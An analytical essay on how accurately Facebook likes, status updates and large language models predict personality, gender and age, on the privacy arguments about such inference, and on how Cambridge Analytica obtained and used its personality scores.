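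The weights in a likes model belong to particular pages. "The Colbert Report", one of the informative likes in 2013, went off the air the following year. A page created after the model was fitted has no weight, so liking it doesn't affect the model's predictions. As people like newer pages, an old model has less information to predict from. Refitting it would require new users who share their likes and fill in a questionnaire.

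How often people use the like button also changes over time. Marengo and Settanni (2024), in *Examining the Postdictive Validity of Self-Report Big Five Personality Traits*, counted the pages that 601 Italian users liked in each of ten years. The average rose from 26 in the first year to a peak of 98 two years before the period ended in 2018. Since the first SVD dimension partly measures how many pages someone has liked, a model fitted in a year with few likes could score an ordinary user from a year with many likes as an unusually heavy user.

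### Ten years of Italian likes

Marengo and Settanni studied whether the links between likes and personality last. They recruited people through a chain of contacts that began with ten university students, and 2,349 people supplied both questionnaire answers and likes. The study used the 601 who had at least ten years of likes. About 74% were women and 80% were 30 or younger, so the age and gender mix is nearly the same as in myPersonality, though the country and period differ.

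In 2018, the 601 participants answered a ten-item personality questionnaire with two statements per trait. They had liked 434,252 different pages, far too many to analyze individually in a sample of that size, so the researchers replaced each page with its Facebook category and used LDA to group the categories into 20 topics. For each of ten years, they correlated the number of likes a person had in each topic with that person's trait scores, then averaged the yearly correlations.

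- Conscientiousness went with fewer likes in every topic. The strongest average correlation was −0.15, for musicians and entertainment. Those for video games, for artists and photographers, and for "just for fun" pages were all −0.14.
- Openness correlated at 0.10 or 0.11 with four topics, which covered the arts, films and books, photography and music.
- Extraversion correlated at 0.12 with nightclubs and at 0.10 with restaurants and food companies.
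- Agreeableness and emotional stability had no average correlation as large as 0.10 with any topic.

The results for conscientiousness may have little to do with interests. The topic scores are counts, so someone who rarely clicks "like" will score low on every topic. Conscientious people liked fewer pages overall, and this correlation (−0.15) was as strong as the strongest one between conscientiousness and any topic. Openness showed the opposite pattern, with more open people liking more pages overall (a correlation of 0.10). Only extraversion was correlated with particular topics but not notably with the total number of likes.

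This could also explain why conscientiousness had the most consistent links with likes in Italy but was the least predictable trait in 2013. Marengo and Settanni suggest that differences in samples and methods may be the cause.

Correlations of 0.10 to 0.15 look much weaker than the 0.29 to 0.43 of the 2013 study, but they measure different things. Each Italian figure describes one topic, whereas a regression combines all its inputs. If k topics each correlate at r with a trait, and at c with one another, the best weighted sum of them has a correlation R with the trait, where

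R² = kr² / (1 + (k − 1)c)

If 20 topics each correlated with a trait at 0.10, their combined R would be 0.45 if the topics were unrelated and 0.14 if they correlated with one another at 0.5. The single-topic results therefore fit either a model as good as the one from 2013 or a nearly useless one. The lower end is more likely for conscientiousness, because the scores are counts and heavy users score high on most topics, which makes the topics correlate.

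### How steady were the links?

Marengo and Settanni found that the correlations between topics and traits varied little over the decade. They compared every pair of years for each topic and trait, which made more than 900 comparisons per trait. Only 14 differences were significant for openness, five for agreeableness, and one to three for each of the other traits. Openness was more strongly related to recent likes than to old ones, perhaps because open people keep taking up new interests.

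The test could detect only large changes, however. With 601 people and a correction for 45 comparisons per topic, two correlations had to differ by about 0.19 to count as different. A correlation of −0.15 could have disappeared in one year without the test flagging it. The narrow ranges that the researchers report around their averages, such as −0.18 to −0.14, are better evidence that the correlations were stable. A sample of 601 people would normally give a much wider range, so these ranges probably reflect differences between the ten years, which must have been small.

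The study tracks categories, which last longer than individual pages. "Musician/band" was a category in both 2009 and 2018, although the bands that people liked had changed. A model fitted on categories might therefore stay accurate for longer than one fitted on pages, but it could not distinguish one band's fans from another's.

A direct test would fit a model to Americans' likes from 2012 and use it to score Italians in 2018. It would need pages that both groups like, or features such as page categories that don't depend on particular pages. Kosinski and colleagues tested their model only on Americans from the same app, and Marengo and Settanni did not fit a predictive model.

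### Status updates do better for gender and age

Researchers can check the likes results against posts by the same volunteers. Schwartz and colleagues analyzed 15.4 million status updates from users who had written at least 1,000 words in English. They counted words, short phrases and automatically learned topics. Then they fitted a linear classifier for gender and ridge regressions for age and personality on three-quarters of the users, and tested them on the rest.

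Their model labelled 91.9% of people's genders correctly. The 2013 likes model's AUC of 0.93 corresponds to about 86% accuracy for the same mix of men and women. For age, their model's correlation was 0.84, compared with 0.75 for likes, and its typical error was about 4.9 years, compared with 6.6. The error was smaller partly because ages varied less in their sample.

*Inferring Human Traits From Facebook Statuses* (Cutler and Kulis, 2018) used a simpler method on more people. A penalised regression that gave a weight to each of 40,000 common words predicted gender correctly for 90.3% of users. Expanding the vocabulary to 500,000 words raised this to 92.8%. A neural network with 49 layers reached 90.1%, although it worked from shorter text.

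Neither study predicted personality much better than likes did. The table gives correlations with questionnaire scores. Cutler and Kulis reported the share of variation explained, so their column shows the square roots of their figures.

| Trait | Likes, 2013 | Schwartz and colleagues | Cutler and Kulis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.41 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.29 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
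| Extraversion | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| Agreeableness | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.30 |
| Neuroticism | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.32 |

Only conscientiousness gained noticeably. Satisfaction with life was about as hard to predict from text (0.18) as from likes (0.17). All three studies used myPersonality volunteers. Marengo, Montag and colleagues (2022) explain in *Mining Digital Traces of Facebook Activity for the Prediction of Individual Differences* that researchers rarely collect a fresh sample because Facebook had closed its data interface to independent scientists. They also report that models combining several kinds of trace, such as posts and likes, tend to predict better than models using one.

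Cutler and Kulis found that their model for telling atheists from agnostics had partly learned to guess gender and use it as a clue to religion. The model gave large weights to many gendered words, and its predictions were more closely tied to gender than the users' actual religion was. It could therefore fail on a new group in which gender and religion are related differently.

### Language models and demographic attributes

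All the models described so far learned from thousands of people whose age, gender or personality the researchers already knew. A large language model, such as the ones behind ChatGPT, can attempt the task without such examples. In this approach, called zero-shot inference, researchers give the model a person's posts and ask for an age or a personality score. The model relies on associations it learned from a huge body of training text.

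*SPARC* (2026) describes an early test by Staab and colleagues, in which language models inferred eight personal attributes from 520 real Reddit profiles. The models did not depend on memorising the profiles. The researchers did not release the profiles because they are sensitive, and a later project created more than 7,800 artificial comments for public use.

Chen, Tag and colleagues (2025), in *When Ads Become Profiles*, tested a language model on ads that Facebook showed to volunteers in the Australian Ad Observatory, a citizen science project. The volunteers used a browser plugin that recorded the ads between 2021 and 2023. The researchers gave 435,314 of these ad views, from 891 people, to Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, which summarised each browsing session and then combined the summaries into a profile of each person.

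With a prompt about Australian culture, the model guessed gender correctly for 76% of people. Without that prompt, it chose the correct age bracket out of seven for 41%, and its guesses were off by 0.85 brackets on average. For income, it did no better than always choosing the most common bracket in the census, at 9%. Facebook had already chosen which ads to show each person, so the language model was partly recovering Facebook's guesses.

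The 76% accuracy is less impressive than the comparison with the census makes it look. Only 36% of these volunteers were of the gender that is more common in the census, so always guessing the other gender would have been right for 64% of them.

In *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, Zaman and Garimella (2026) studied chats from people outside the Western countries that dominate this research. In February 2026 they paid 1,057 people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan to donate their complete ChatGPT histories. They removed every message in which users stated their age, gender, family role, religion or ethnicity. They then used Llama 3.3, a model with freely downloadable weights, to infer each person's gender, age bracket and country from the remaining messages.

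They used F1, a measure that runs from 0 to 1. For each group, it combines the share of people the model places in the group who belong there with the share of the group's members the model correctly identifies. They averaged F1 across the groups, weighted by group size.

| Attribute | Always the commonest answer | Model trained on these users | Llama 3.3, no examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 0.26 | 0.52 | 0.86 |
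| Gender | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| Age (four brackets) | 0.23 | 0.48 | 0.51 |

The language model's advantage was large for country, moderate for gender and small for age. It helped that Portuguese gives Brazilians away.

Llama correctly identified 89% of the men but only half of the women, and it put none of the 59 people aged 45 or over in the correct age bracket. It assigned about half of the Pakistani users and a quarter of the Nigerians to other countries, often the United States or Britain. In 600 of the model's written explanations, Zaman and Garimella found it citing technical topics as signs of being male or Western, and fluent English as a sign of being American. These explanations may not describe how the model reached its answers, but they are consistent with its errors.

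These results show how a model trained in one place can fail in another. A regression fitted to American likes would probably fail in a similar way abroad. It would give an English-language page the same weight it had among Americans, although liking that page in Lagos or Lahore may indicate something quite different.

Converting the gender results to shares of correct labels allows a rough comparison across data sources:

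| Data | Method | Correct gender | Guessing the commoner gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook likes | Regression on labelled users | About 86% | 62% |
| Status updates | Linear model on labelled users | 91.9% | 62% |
| Facebook ads | Language model, no examples | 76% | 64% |
| ChatGPT histories | Language model, no examples | 76% | 66% |

The older models still lead, but they have the advantage of learning from labelled examples and being tested on people like those they learned from. Language models may well close the gap. On 100 browsing sessions, Gemini 2.0 Flash was right about gender 60% of the time, GPT-5 76% and human judges 74%. The margin of error is about eight points, so GPT-5 and the humans are level, but the gain between generations of models is probably real. The separate 76% result for complete ad histories came from Gemini 2.0 Flash, the weaker model.

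Even at equal accuracy, a language model would be easier to use, because someone who wants to guess strangers' genders from their posts no longer has to find thousands of people willing to disclose their own.

### Language models and personality

Zero-shot personality scores have improved less. In *Large language models can infer psychological dispositions of social media users*, Peters and Matz (2024) gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 the latest 200 status updates from each of 1,000 myPersonality users. They asked the models to rate each user from 1 to 5 on each trait and averaged the ratings over three rounds. The ratings correlated with questionnaire scores at 0.27 on average for GPT-3.5 and 0.31 for GPT-4. GPT-4 was more accurate on every trait, but none of the differences was statistically significant.

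Peters and Matz describe this accuracy as similar to that of models trained for the task. That is slightly generous, because Schwartz and colleagues' trained model averaged 0.35 even though some people in their study had answered only 20 questions. Everyone in the GPT study had answered 100, which makes the scores easier to predict. For openness, the trained model reached 0.42 and GPT-4 reached 0.33.

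The Italian study *Inferring Personality From Social Media Activity Using Large Language Models* (Marengo, Montag and Settanni, 2025) shows how the method performs on other people. Its 1,214 users came from the same 2018 recruitment as the study of likes. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro rated two years of each person's posts, with ten ratings for each year, and the researchers averaged all the ratings. The correlations also control for age and sex.

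| Trait | GPT-4, myPersonality users | Two models combined, Italian users | Italian users, corrected for noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.31 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.26 | 0.17 | 0.23 |
| Extraversion | 0.32 | 0.23 | 0.27 |
| Agreeableness | 0.32 | 0.14 | 0.24 |
| Neuroticism | 0.29 | 0.13 | 0.18 |

The raw Italian correlations are little more than half as high on average. Language and country might explain this, but so might the ten-item questionnaire and the smaller number of posts, about 94 per person over the two years. Correcting for noise closes part of the gap, but the correction may be too large. Marengo and colleagues based it on how closely people's answers to the two statements for each trait agreed, and for agreeableness this agreement was poor, at 0.32. According to the earlier Italian study, this measure may not suit such short scales, and their test–retest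 reliability is expected to be at least 0.79. With that value, the correlation for agreeableness would rise only from 0.14 to 0.16.

GPT-4o's and Gemini's ratings agreed with each other far more than with the users' ratings of themselves. The correlation between the two models was 0.58 to 0.83, depending on the trait. Both models apparently pick up the same cues in people's posts, many of which have little to do with how people describe themselves.

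The models' scores also need adjusting before anyone could use them. Marengo and colleagues report that the combined ratings explained 72% of the variation in openness "relative to random guesses", but those guesses were numbers drawn evenly from 1 to 7. Guessing the average for everyone is a much stronger baseline. In the overlapping sample of 601 people, openness had a standard deviation of 1.11, so guessing the average would give a mean squared error of about 1.23, compared with 1.52 for the models. The models did worse than guessing the average on all five traits, and worst on conscientiousness, which they rated far too low. The ratings contain some information about who scores higher than whom, but turning them into accurate scores requires labelled users, which the zero-shot method was supposed to make unnecessary.

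Text that people produce for a study may be more revealing than ordinary posts. *Assessing Personality Using Zero-Shot Generative AI Scoring of Brief Open-Ended Text* (*Nature Human Behaviour*, 2026) used language models to score streams of thought and daily video diaries. The scores matched self-reports at least as well as benchmarks such as ratings by people who know the person did. The result does not carry over to existing traces such as liked pages or birthday greetings on Facebook, which differ a good deal from a stream of thought.

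The highest recent figures come from *Personality Inference From Semistructured Interviews Using Large Language Models* (Zhu, Maharjan and colleagues, 2026), which used interview transcripts and trait scores from a ten-item questionnaire for 518 American adults. Simply asking GPT-5 mini for scores gave weak and inconsistent results. When the researchers trained GPT-4.1 mini further on 80% of the interviews, its predictions for the remaining 20% correlated with the questionnaire scores at up to 0.72 for conscientiousness and 0.63 for agreeableness.

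The test group had only about 104 people, so the correlation of 0.72 could easily have been anywhere from 0.61 to 0.80. It also comes from the better of two training runs, and the results for extraversion differed between the runs. The participants came from five studies, of firefighters, patients with multiple sclerosis, injured or traumatised adults, students and other local adults, each with its own interview questions. A model could learn to recognise firefighters and predict their average score. That would raise the correlation in this test without improving the model's predictions of how firefighters differ from each other, or its predictions for people outside these five groups.

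Noise in the personality questionnaire also limits the measured accuracy of any prediction. Predictions from likes and posts are mostly well below that limit, so the main problem is that likes and posts reveal little about personality.

Researchers can also avoid the questionnaire by defining traits from behaviour. *Latent human traits in the language of social media* derives five factors from the words people use online and reports that they are stable over time and across groups, and sometimes generalise better than the Big Five. This removes the noise in people's answers, but scores on these factors lack the established meaning of an extraversion score.

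## Weighing the privacy risk against the accuracy

Many privacy researchers argue that a model can threaten privacy even if it puts only 60 in 100 people on the correct side of the average. They think the danger depends mostly on how many people a company can score and what it does with the scores, so poor accuracy offers little protection. Their argument rests on five claims, some stronger than others.

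### Weak scores sort large groups

Suppose a company has the likes of a million people and wants to reach extraverts. Its model's predictions correlate with questionnaire scores at 0.40, as in 2013, and it selects the 100,000 people with the highest predictions. On a bell curve, the top tenth average 1.755 standard deviations above the mean. The selected people's actual extraversion is closer to the mean than that, because the predictions are imperfect. Multiplying by the correlation gives their expected average:

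1.755 × 0.40 = 0.70 standard deviations above the mean

About 77,000 of them are more extraverted than average, compared with 50,000 in a random group of the same size. Weaker models do less well but still clearly beat chance:

| Correlation | Average actual score of the 100,000, in standard deviations | Above average | In the actual top tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (random choice) | 0 | 50,000 | 10,000 |
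| 0.22 | 0.39 | 65,000 | 18,000 |
| 0.30 | 0.53 | 71,000 | 22,000 |
| 0.40 | 0.70 | 77,000 | 27,000 |

A company can target a trait more accurately by selecting fewer people. If it takes only the 10,000 people with the highest predictions, and those predictions have a correlation of 0.40 with the trait, the group averages 1.07 standard deviations above the mean, and about seven in eight of its members are above average.

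The privacy risk shrinks as the model gets worse, because the group average falls in proportion to the correlation. But it shrinks more slowly than the usual measure of accuracy for one person. Halving the correlation from 0.40 to 0.20 halves the group average, from 0.70 to 0.35, while the reduction in typical error falls from 8% to 2%. Someone who judges the model by its errors about individuals will therefore underestimate how well it sorts a large group of people.

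A company can also make up for a weak model by scoring more people. In *Predictive privacy* (2023), AI ethics researcher Rainer Mühlhoff points out that the owner of a finished model can apply it to millions of users at almost no extra cost. The figures in the table hold only if these users resemble the people the model was trained on, and the model would probably be less accurate in another country or decade.

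### Errors harm people too

If the company is selling party cruises, its 23,000 mistakes cost little, since some quiet people see an advert they ignore. Other labels do more damage. The total harm from labelling a group of people can be written as

harm = number labelled × (s × E + (1 − s) × M)

where s is the share of labels that are right, E is the average harm to someone the label fits, and M is the average harm to someone it doesn't fit. If E and M are equal, s drops out, and the total depends only on how many people get the label. If wrong labels do no harm, the total falls in proportion to accuracy.

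Real cases lie between the two. If a lender turns down an applicant over a predicted trait, the applicant loses the loan whether or not the prediction is correct, so E and M are about the same. A teenager whose parents receive a hint that he is gay may find it easier to deny if it is false, which would make M smaller than E. Where the police persecute gay men, denial may not help. Kosinski and colleagues warned in 2013 that such predictions could threaten a person's freedom or life "even if incorrect".

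Some errors come from the way a company uses its model. *Enhancing Transparency* assumes a company would target the 10% of users its model ranks highest. In the paper's sample, only 0.4% of people scored 5 or more on neuroticism. Even if a perfect model ranked all of them first, 96% of the people targeted would score below 5. The company could fix this by targeting a smaller share of users.

In *A Right to Reasonable Inferences* (2019), the legal scholars Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt argue that an inference can affect a person's life whether or not it is accurate, because the effect comes from how others treat that person. They add that organisations often deploy such methods because they believe the methods are accurate or expect more revenue. But a manager who reads that a model identifies gay men "in 88% of cases" may assume that 88% of the men it flags are gay, when the figure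 can be only 15% if few of the men it scores are gay.

Errors offer some protection, because a careful reader would give little weight to a flag that is usually wrong, and few people would buy a tool that everyone knew was useless. Errors still harm people, but how much depends on the decision at stake and on how far the decision-maker overrates the model.

Wachter and Mittelstadt also warn that people who suspect companies are profiling them may censor themselves online, even if the companies predict nothing about them. The research they cite for this is about government surveillance, so it is unclear how much worrying about likes changes people's behavior.

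### Avoiding revealing pages gives little cover

Avoiding pages that state a trait would not help most users keep it private. In the 2013 study, fewer than 5% of users labelled gay had liked an explicitly gay page. Good predictors of that label for men included "Mac Cosmetics" and "Wicked The Musical".

Users would struggle to guess which other pages to avoid. Liking "Curly Fries" was one of the best predictors of high intelligence, though Kosinski and colleagues saw no obvious connection between the two. People whose parents had separated were more likely to like a page called "If I'm with you then I'm with you I don't want anybody else". Someone might have guessed that link from a stereotype, but nobody outside the company can see its model's weights, which change whenever the company refits the model.

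Liking no pages would prevent predictions by a model that uses only likes, but users would have to give up the feature, and it would not prevent predictions from other records. Kosinski and colleagues cite earlier research in which a person's position in a network of Facebook friends predicted sexual orientation, and users cannot control what their friends disclose.

This claim holds up well except for pages such as "Being Gay". Liking that page comes close to announcing that one is gay, so the few people tempted to like such a page do gain privacy by not doing so.

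### A minority discloses, and models predict the rest

A model needs labels from only a small share of the people it will score. *Big Data's End Run Around Procedural Privacy Protections* (Barocas and Nissenbaum, 2014) explains how the retailer Target got the labels it used to predict pregnancies. Some customers had signed up for its baby shower registry, so Target knew they were pregnant. Its analysts looked for what set these women's shopping apart, then searched for the same pattern in other customers' records. By choosing to tell Target, the registered women made other women's pregnancies predictable.

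Barocas and Nissenbaum use the term "tyranny of the minority" for cases where information disclosed by a few people makes it possible to infer the same information about people who have not disclosed it. In the 2013 study, only 856 of the 58,466 volunteers (1.5%) had an answer on record about drug use. That was enough for the model to tell drug users from non-users better than chance, and it could then make the same prediction for the other 98.5%, or for anyone else whose likes were available.

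One person's refusal to disclose makes little difference, because leaving out one of the 54,373 people with personality scores would not noticeably change any weight in the model. Removing names protects the people who supplied the data, but everyone else remains as predictable as before because, as Mühlhoff notes, training a model requires only people's likes paired with the trait.

However, Barocas and Nissenbaum argue that refusing to disclose a trait loses its value only as the people who do disclose it come to resemble the whole population. People who disclose drug use or sexual orientation may not. A man who fills in "Interested in" on his profile is comfortable with others knowing the answer, and he may like different pages from a man who hides it. A model trained on openly gay men might therefore miss many who are not open. This is hard to check because people who hide the trait are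 missing from both the training and test data. The argument is more secure for traits such as age, which people disclose or withhold for trivial reasons, than for the traits they most want to hide.

It is also hard to say who is at fault. In an earlier paper with the same main title, *Predictive privacy* (2021), Mühlhoff writes that users have a duty to make sure their data doesn't facilitate the mistreatment of others. That seems to ask too much of, say, a gay user who wants to be open about being gay. The duty better fits the company that builds the model, which can see what the model is for and decide not to use it.

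### The same likes can serve many predictions

The same set of dimensions can be used to predict any trait that has labels. *Enhancing Transparency* used the same 100 for 23 tasks, including predicting whether someone was a Muslim and whether their IQ was below 90. A single like can also be evidence about several traits. In 2013, liking "Barack Obama" was clearly related to being a Democrat, but the page was also relatively popular with Christians, African Americans and gay users.

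Likes can help predict something that did not yet exist when they were collected. *Psycho-Demographic Analysis of the Facebook Rainbow Campaign* used myPersonality profiles recorded between 2009 and 2011. Over four days in July 2015, after the US Supreme Court legalised same-sex marriage nationwide, the researchers downloaded the current profile pictures of 799,091 of these users. Software found a rainbow filter on 7% of them. A model that combined likes with other profile data predicted who had added the filter, with an AUC of 0.76. The volunteers had agreed to research on their profiles but could not have anticipated this use.

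Stored records can also be sold. In late 2026 the bankrupt chatbot company Character.AI put users' chats up for auction despite objections from 42 attorneys general (Hong, 2026, *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday*).

Wachter and Mittelstadt conclude that almost any data can become sensitive once someone can infer a protected trait from it. But Facebook likes don't reveal every trait. In 2013 they were poor predictors of life satisfaction and of whether a user's parents had stayed together. People can't know what others will be able to predict from their likes, but many attempts will reveal very little.

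### Is a prediction a breach of privacy?

Privacy usually means control over information about oneself. If a model guesses someone's trait from other people's data, nobody has leaked or stolen anything, so it is debatable whether the guess invades privacy.

Mühlhoff argues that a prediction about a person can violate their "predictive privacy". Under the 2021 definition, this happens when someone uses many other people's data to predict sensitive information about a person, without that person's knowledge or against their will, and the prediction leads to decisions that affect anyone's well-being or freedom. The prediction does not have to be right. The 2023 definition is broader and requires only that unequal treatment could result.

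His main objection is to the step from a probability to a decision, which he calls crossing the "prediction gap". Suppose a model gives a user a 33% probability of being a woman. That figure describes people with similar likes, two-thirds of whom are men. A company that classifies the user as male ignores the one-in-three chance that it is wrong.

Other writers set a lower bar. Imagine a lender that scores applicants for conscientiousness from their likes, with a correlation of 0.29.

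- Michele Loi and Markus Christen, whose work Mühlhoff discusses, measure lost privacy by the valid inferences that the data allow. By that standard the applicants lose little, because the likes support only a vague conclusion about any one of them.
- Wachter and Mittelstadt propose a right to reasonable inferences. The lender would have to show beforehand that likes are an acceptable basis for the decision, that conscientiousness is relevant to it and that the method is reliable. Applicants could also challenge the result.
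- Mühlhoff would object even if the lender passed this test, because he considers it generally wrong to treat people on the basis of predictions, however reasonable.

Mühlhoff's principle is hard to apply consistently. It seems to forbid a doctor from offering extra checks to smokers, yet he counts the link between smoking and cancer as beneficial knowledge and accepts that predictive privacy has to be balanced against such uses. Wachter and Mittelstadt's test is easier to apply, but it leaves open what "reliable" means. The lender could point out that its highest-scoring tenth is about half a standard deviation more conscientious on average. An applicant could reply that the score puts four people in ten on the wrong side of the average. Both would be correct, so the test needs to specify whether a method must be reliable for the group or for the applicant. For a decision about one person's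 loan, the method should be reliable for the applicant.

In 2023 Mühlhoff added a second definition, in which predictive privacy protects a community against the power of large companies to make predictions. This definition better fits the sorting of a million people, because a company can treat the 100,000 it selects differently from everyone else even if none of them suffers a harm worth complaining about.

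### The case that the risk is overstated

The strongest objection is that a personality score may tell advertisers little they don't already know. Suppose the correlation between extraversion and buying cruises is 0.20. If likes are related to buying only through extraversion, a score predicted from likes that correlates at 0.40 with actual extraversion would correlate with buying at 0.40 × 0.20, or 0.08. A record of who booked a cruise last year would almost certainly predict buying better.

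An advertiser with likes and sales records can also predict sales directly from the dimensions with a regression, without using personality. A predicted extraversion score is a weighted sum of those same dimensions, so adding it to the regression cannot improve the fit. The score could help only where sales data are scarce or where the advertiser wants to choose the tone of a message, and whether choosing the tone this way persuades anyone is a separate question.

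This objection seriously weakens the idea that predicted personality is a powerful new tool for advertisers. It weakens the wider privacy concern about likes much less, because the regression on sales still uses them. It also doesn't apply to people who have no other records of the person they are curious about. Kosinski and colleagues list governments and even a user's Facebook friends among those who could run such software, and few of them have sales data.

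Mühlhoff concedes that bank advisers relied on stereotypes to judge creditworthiness long before AI, and that recruiters have always guessed how applicants would perform. Gender is seldom a secret, since a first name usually reveals it more reliably than a model that is 85% accurate. Companies can also make more sensitive guesses without Facebook. Wachter and Mittelstadt mention Austria's postal service, which inferred its customers' political opinions without their consent.

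The main change is the scale. An adviser judges one customer at a time, and a customer who meets a prejudiced adviser can try another bank. If many banks buy scores from the same model, a customer will face the same mistakes at each of them. That is a good reason to worry about widely shared scores, but a weaker reason to worry about likes in particular.

Alarm may also help to sell psychological profiles. Firms that offer them benefit when critics call them frighteningly accurate, and researchers benefit from the attention. The 2013 paper warns of threats to life and freedom, but it also suggests that insurers could stress security in adverts shown to neurotic people and potential threats in adverts shown to calm ones. The warning and the sales pitch depend on the same accuracy figures, which sound better than they are. But exaggerating the accuracy makes errors more dangerous, because people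 are more likely to act on a weak score if they trust it.

Inference can also help people. Kosinski and colleagues suggest that scores based on behaviour may be harder to fake than questionnaire answers and could track changes over time. Mühlhoff mentions research that predicted depression and diabetes from Facebook posts, and Facebook's announcement that it would use AI to spot suicidal users and alert the authorities in acute cases.

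Targeting large groups can also help people. If a charity showed adverts for a helpline to the 100,000 people with the highest predicted neuroticism, at a correlation of 0.30, about 71,000 of them would be more anxious than average. The other 29,000 would see an advert they didn't need. If an employer used the same score to reject those 100,000 people, it would turn away 29,000 who were calmer than average and 71,000 whose anxiety might not affect their work.

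### What the objections leave standing

The claims about avoiding revealing pages and about a minority of users who disclose a trait hold up best, because neither requires very accurate predictions. The claim about the minority remains unproven for people who deliberately hide the trait. Reuse is a real risk for traits that likes predict well, such as age, but a small one for traits they barely predict.

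The claim about sorting groups is arithmetically correct, but it may matter little in practice for advertising by personality, since the advertiser often has better information. Errors do the most harm when someone uses a score to make decisions about individuals, and there a weak model may be worse than a strong one. A lender that switched from a model with a correlation of 0.40 to one with 0.20 would learn less about its applicants' personalities but would refuse more of them for a trait they did not have.

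## Judging claims about targeting by predicted personality

A predicted personality score adds little for an advertiser who already has likes and sales records, but it might help in choosing how to word a message. Cambridge Analytica offered American political campaigns voter profiles based partly on this idea. Its case is mainly useful for judging the scores, and finding out whether personality-matched messages change behaviour requires experiments.

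### How Cambridge Analytica got its scores

In written evidence to a UK parliamentary committee, Aleksandr Kogan, the Cambridge social psychologist who produced the scores, said he met representatives of SCL, Cambridge Analytica's parent, in early 2014 (Kogan, 2018). By his account, SCL first wanted the myPersonality data, but Stillwell refused because he had promised his volunteers that it was for academic use. Stillwell, Kosinski and Kogan then offered to make personality predictions for SCL. SCL dropped Stillwell and Kosinski when they asked for $500,000, and Kogan did the work through a new company, Global Science Research (GSR).

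GSR used much the same method as the 2013 study. In the summer of 2014 the survey firm Qualtrics recruited between 200,000 and 300,000 people, who earned three or four dollars each for answering questions and logging in to Facebook through Kogan's app. GSR used their answers and likes to train a model. The app also collected the likes of their Facebook friends, who had not answered the questions, and GSR used the model to score them too. GSR generally trusted a score only if the person had liked at least ten pages.

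Kogan puts the cost of the survey at about $800,000. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, counted 50 to 65 million friends, including at least 30 million identifiable Americans. SCL therefore paid less than three cents for data on each identifiable American.

In April 2014, Facebook announced that apps would lose access to friends' data, but it gave existing apps another year. Kogan already had an app from his academic research, and according to the FTC's *Complaint* against Cambridge Analytica (2019), this made him an appealing partner. GSR renamed the app and replaced its academic terms of use with commercial ones.

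About half of the survey takers at first refused to share their Facebook data. GSR then added a statement that the app would not download "your name or any other identifiable information". But the app recorded each user's Facebook ID, which leads to their profile. In his evidence, Kogan quotes the linked terms that allowed GSR to sell the data, but does not mention this promise.

GSR matched the scores to voter records by name, date of birth and location. It delivered them to SCL for 11 states in late 2014 and added the other 39 in 2015, along with information on whether people had liked any of about 500 pages SCL had picked.

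### What the investigators established

In its *Opinion of the Commission* (2019), the FTC found that Cambridge Analytica had deceived the app's users. The company was bankrupt and never answered the complaint, so the commissioners accepted the alleged facts. Kogan and Alexander Nix, Cambridge Analytica's chief executive, settled separately and agreed to destroy the data and any algorithms derived from it. According to the FTC, Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion over its own privacy failings.

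Kogan and the FTC disagree about what data GSR gave SCL. Kogan writes that GSR never gave SCL the full likes, only scores, demographic details and the 500 selected pages, which made up about 4% of each friend's likes. The FTC alleged that in April 2015 GSR also handed over the Facebook data used to train the model. If that is right, SCL could have built its own model. Kogan does say that GSR gave all its American data to Eunoia, the company of Christopher Wylie, who had represented SCL in the early talks.

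The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO, 2020), searched 700 terabytes of seized material and tried to reconstruct what SCL had done. It found that SCL had mostly used standard methods and freely available software libraries. The models predicted well for people in the training data, but the ICO judged that accuracy for new people was "likely much lower". Some of SCL's own staff doubted the predictions and worried about how the company described them in public. The ICO also thought SCL may have exaggerated when it advertised having more than 5,000 data points on each of 230 million American adults.

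SCL added GSR's scores to a database of voter files and consumer records, then trained further models to predict partisanship and other attributes. The ICO suspected that some of this work informed advertising in the 2016 presidential election, but it could not tell whether any particular GSR data had reached any particular campaign. It concluded that the GSR data could not have been used in the Brexit referendum because the data covered American voters.

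So the files contain no measurement of anyone's vote changing because of a personality score. They do contain some evidence about accuracy, from Kogan.

### Right about five traits for one person in a hundred

Kogan told the committee that the scores were right about all five traits for about 1% of people and wrong about all five for about 6%. The scores were more accurate than random guesses but less accurate than assuming everyone was average on every trait. In *How Cambridge Analytica's Facebook targeting model really worked* (The Conversation, 2018), Matthew Hindman, who studies how digital companies build audiences, reported an email in which Kogan gave the correlation between predicted and actual scores as about 0.3 for every trait.

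The evidence does not define "right". One definition fits all the numbers. Suppose Kogan divided people into low, middle and high thirds on each trait and counted a prediction as right if it named the correct third. At a correlation of 0.3, bell-curve arithmetic gives a 42% chance of being right on one trait, compared with 33% for a blind guess. If the five traits are unrelated, then

- the chance of being right on all five is 0.42⁵, or about 1.3%
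- the chance of being wrong on all five is 0.58⁵, or about 6.5%

Blind guessing would give 0.4% and 13%. Kogan's figures are therefore what one would expect from a model with a correlation of 0.3, since five weak predictions are rarely all correct at once, and they don't show that the model failed. Raising the correlation to 0.34, the average for the 2013 model, changes the two figures only to 1.5% and 5.8%.

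### How a useful score can lose to the average

Scores containing real information can be worse than no scores at all because of how widely they are spread.

Put a trait on a scale where the average is 0 and the standard deviation is 1. Let the predicted scores have a standard deviation of b and a correlation of r with the actual ones. The average squared error is then

error = 1 + b² − 2br

Predicting the average score for everyone means b = 0, so the error is 1. If the predictions are as spread out as the real scores, b = 1 and the error is 2(1 − r). The error is smallest when b = r, where it equals 1 − r².

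| Prediction, with r = 0.3 | Average squared error |
|---|---|
| A random score for each person (r = 0) | 2 |
| Scores as spread out as the real ones | 1.4 |
| The average for everyone | 1 |
| Scores shrunk to the best spread | 0.91 |

This is the order Kogan describes, with his scores more accurate than a random guess but less accurate than the average. At a correlation of 0.3, people with a predicted score of 2, which is very high, have an average actual score of only 0.6. Reporting 2 for them is therefore 1.4 too high on average, while reporting 0 is only 0.6 too low. Reporting 0.6 would be best.

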